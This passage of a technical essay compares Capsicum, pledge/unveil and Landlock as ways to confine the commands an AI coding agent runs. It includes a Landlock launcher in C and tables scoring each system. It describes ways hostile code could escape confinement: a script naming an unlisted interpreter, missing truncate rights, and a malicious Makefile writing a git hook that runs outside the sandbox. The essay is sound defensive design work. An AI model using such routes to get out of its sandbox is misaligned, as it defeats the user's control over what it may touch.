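Two gaps remain at exec. In one revision of OpenBSD's *kern_exec.c*, the kernel ignores `unveil` when it looks up the interpreter named on a script's first line. A hostile test could therefore start a program outside the list by writing a short script, though the promises would still apply to that program. Second, `unveil` restricts which program may start but not its arguments. flak gives the example of a web server that may start only itself, which an attacker could restart with `/etc/passwd` as its log file.

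The developers never intended this use, and a slide by OpenBSD warns that `unveil` "isn't a wrapper to be 'applied afterwards'".

### Landlock with an empty network

Su and Wen enforced their policy with Landlock and a private network. In this version, `allow` stands for opening a path and adding a rule for it, and the ruleset handles every right that the kernel supports:

```c
unshare(CLONE_NEWUSER | CLONE_NEWNET);
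prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);

allow(rs, "/usr", READ | EXECUTE);
allow(rs, "/etc", READ);
allow(rs, "/dev/null", READ | WRITE);
allow(rs, "/home/ana/project",
      READ | EXECUTE | WRITE | TRUNCATE | CREATE | REMOVE | REFER);
landlock_restrict_self(rs, 0);
execl("/bin/bash", "bash", "-c", "make test", NULL);
```

On most current distributions, `/bin` and `/lib` are links into `/usr`, so one rule for `/usr` covers all three. The first line creates a Linux network namespace with no outside connection. It needs a user namespace, which some systems forbid. On those systems, the launcher can instead use Landlock's TCP and UDP rules, or a seccomp filter that stops the command from creating internet sockets, as Codex did in 2025.

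The new network namespace also starts with its loopback interface switched off, so tests that connect to a server on the same machine fail until the launcher turns it on. The other two systems, as set up here, don't allow such servers at all.

After creating the network namespace, a launcher on a kernel with Landlock ABI version 12 should also forbid the creation of new namespaces and the use of Linux capabilities.

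#### A missing right

Su and Wen's published ruleset grants W the rights to read, write, execute, create and remove files, but it doesn't mention truncation. If their code handles truncation without granting it, the compiler may be unable to overwrite files from the previous run. If the code doesn't handle it, a hostile test can empty any file that Ana can write, including her documents, which would make the first line of their specification false. Salaün strongly recommends granting or withholding the write and truncate rights together.

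Even with that fixed, `writes(P) ⊆ W` covers only file contents, so a test can still change the permissions and timestamps of Ana's other files.

#### Exec and libraries

Starting programs causes few problems. The shell, compiler and interpreter start by path as usual, and each inherits the restrictions.

Programs usually fail because a file is missing from the list. For example, if Ana's Python is under her home directory, the kernel won't start it. Landlock does not restrict `access`, the call that checks whether a file is readable, so `access` may succeed on `~/.config/tool` even though the program then fails to open it.

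### Removing, filtering and limiting

The table follows one run with the three launchers above. It assumes that the unveiled paths survive exec and that the promises include `error`.

| Step | Capsicum | `pledge` and `unveil` | Landlock and an empty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `make` opens `Makefile` | Fails | Works | Works |
| `make` starts `/bin/sh` | Fails | Works | Works |
| The compiler reads `/usr/include/stdio.h` | Fails | Works | Works |
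| A test reads Ana's SSH key | Fails | Fails; the key appears not to exist | Fails; the test can still learn the key's size |
| A test changes the permissions of a file outside W | Fails | Fails | **Works** |
| A test contacts a server | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The results differ because each system treats path names differently. When the compiler tries to open `/usr/include/stdio.h`, Capsicum blocks the request because it uses a global path, regardless of which file the path leads to. The kernel has removed the compiler's access to the global namespace, so the compiler can reach the file only through a descriptor.

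Landlock and `unveil` filter the namespace. The kernel looks up the path as usual and checks whether a rule covers it. Unmodified programs work if the rules are broad enough, but a rule that is too broad exposes files without causing an error.

`pledge` limits the kinds of operation a process can perform, such as opening files for reading. Its `rpath` promise covers both `stdio.h` and the SSH key, so it can't allow the compiler to read one but not the other. Without `unveil`, the launcher could enforce `net(P) = ∅` but neither line about files.

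The Landlock launcher also replaces the machine's network with an empty one, much as bubblewrap replaces the file system.

### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Capsicum | `pledge` and `unveil` | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only through held handles | **Nearly passes.** A process cannot open anything by a global name, though it can read some approved system settings. | **Depends on the promises.** A process with only `stdio` comes close, but one with `rpath` opens files by name. | **Fails.** A process opens files by name, and the kernel checks its rules. |
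| Handles can be narrowed | **Passes.** `cap_rights_limit` removes rights from an open descriptor. | **Fails.** A promise applies to all descriptors, so a process cannot weaken just one. | **Mostly fails.** The kernel fixes a descriptor's rights when the process opens the file. |
| Handles can be passed on | **Passes.** A process can send files, directories, sockets and process descriptors with their limits intact. | **Partly passes.** A process can send open files but not directories. | **Partly passes.** Open files keep their limits, but a directory descriptor does not let the receiver open the files below it. |
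| The restriction cannot be undone | **Passes.** FreeBSD has no call that leaves capability mode. | **Passes within one program.** Promises can only shrink, and a program can lock its list of paths. | **Passes.** A process can only add layers, apart from the flag that gives all its threads one domain. |
| It carries over to programs launched later | **Passes.** Every later program starts in capability mode. | **Fails by default.** The launcher has to set `execpromises`. | **Passes.** Every later program starts in the same domain. |

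Capsicum scores best but cannot run the task. The first three tests measure how well a process can use handles, but `make`, the compiler and Python barely use handles that way. An agent's launcher depends on the last two tests, which Landlock passes and an OpenBSD launcher can pass with `execpromises`.

### Purity against use

The case for Capsicum as the only capability system among the three is easy to see in this task, because it includes a compiler that takes file names from somebody else. Suppose a malicious `Makefile` contains this line:

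```
cc -o .git/hooks/pre-commit hook.c
```

The compiler writes a git hook, which git later runs outside the sandbox. The Landlock launcher allows the write because the hook is inside W. The compiler can write anywhere in the project, and it writes to whatever filename it receives, as Hardy's compiler did with the billing records. On OpenBSD, a narrower `unveil` rule for `.git` would block the write, but someone has to think to add it. A compiler that held only a descriptor for its output file could not write the hook.

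Capsicum gives this protection only if the program divides access carefully among its descriptors. The launcher shown earlier passes one descriptor for the whole of W, so a modified compiler could still use it to write the hook. A directory descriptor cannot exclude a subdirectory, and neither can an additive Landlock rule.

Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, argues that Capsicum applies one principle to every resource, while seccomp and `pledge` sort system calls, even though different calls often do the same thing. For example, a seccomp filter can block `open` but allow `openat`. Su and Wen's ruleset has a similar problem, since it restricts writing but not truncation. For complex programs, Anderson finds promises such as `wpath` "effectively meaningless", because a program that must write one private file gets permission to write them all. He helped design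 Capsicum, so he is not neutral, but this objection still applies to a program that uses `pledge` alone.

His other objections apply less today. He warned about the race between checking a path and using it, but that warning applies to filters at the system call boundary, whereas `unveil` and Landlock check the file or directory that the kernel has found. He also called the loss of promises on exec the greatest weakness of `pledge`, but OpenBSD's developers proposed `execpromises` about two months later.

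Freeland calls groups of rights such as promises "privilege silos", because a program that needs one right in a group has to take them all. His example is a background service that passes messages to a device and sometimes has to signal the program that made a request. With `pledge`, the service needs the `proc` promise, which also lets it create processes. With Capsicum, a Casper helper can send the signals. He concedes that Casper services are rather like silos themselves unless the programmer limits them.

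A sandbox protects nobody until programs run in it. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News called Capsicum "a very clean design, but correct to a fault", because it is all or nothing for software not written for it. OpenBSD's calls let a program start with loose confinement, which is consistent with the adoption figures for the two systems. A sandbox that few programs use may also be dropped. BSD.lv's *DevSecFlops* (2025) reports that Apple has deprecated its interface for sandboxing from source code and that Java has discontinued its security manager, though it doesn't give the reasons.

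The reply is right for Ana's test suite, since a sandbox is useless if `make` cannot open its `Makefile`. But the popularity of `pledge` matters less here than it seems to, because, as another Hacker News commenter pointed out, a program can choose not to call `pledge`. That hardly matters for OpenBSD's own tools, where the danger is a bug in non-malicious code. But a malicious `Makefile` will not restrict itself, however many other programs do. Ana needs a restriction that the launcher imposes and every later program inherits, which Landlock provides by default.

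Capsicum's strictness causes almost no difficulty for the picture viewer, because its author can open the picture first and add a few lines before the decoder runs. Anderson notes that for programs that only use files they already hold, Capsicum can enforce the same restrictions as `pledge` or seccomp. His more complex example is bhyve, FreeBSD's virtual machine manager, which needed only minimal changes. In both cases the author controls the code, whereas an agent's author controls almost none of the code the agent runs.

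### Agent products on the BSDs

No agent product seems to confine its commands with Capsicum. The nearest example for `pledge` is the virtual machine for Harn, a programming language. Its source code (*harn-vm 0.8.73* on Docs.rs) includes an OpenBSD sandbox with settings for network access and writing to a workspace, much like the modes in Codex. It is unclear whether anyone uses Harn to run an AI agent on OpenBSD.

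According to a comment in *harn-vm 0.8.34*, an earlier version on Docs.rs, the sandbox applies `pledge` and `unveil` just before it starts each command. Ordinary promises would be lost when the command starts, so this protects the user only if Harn also sets `execpromises`.
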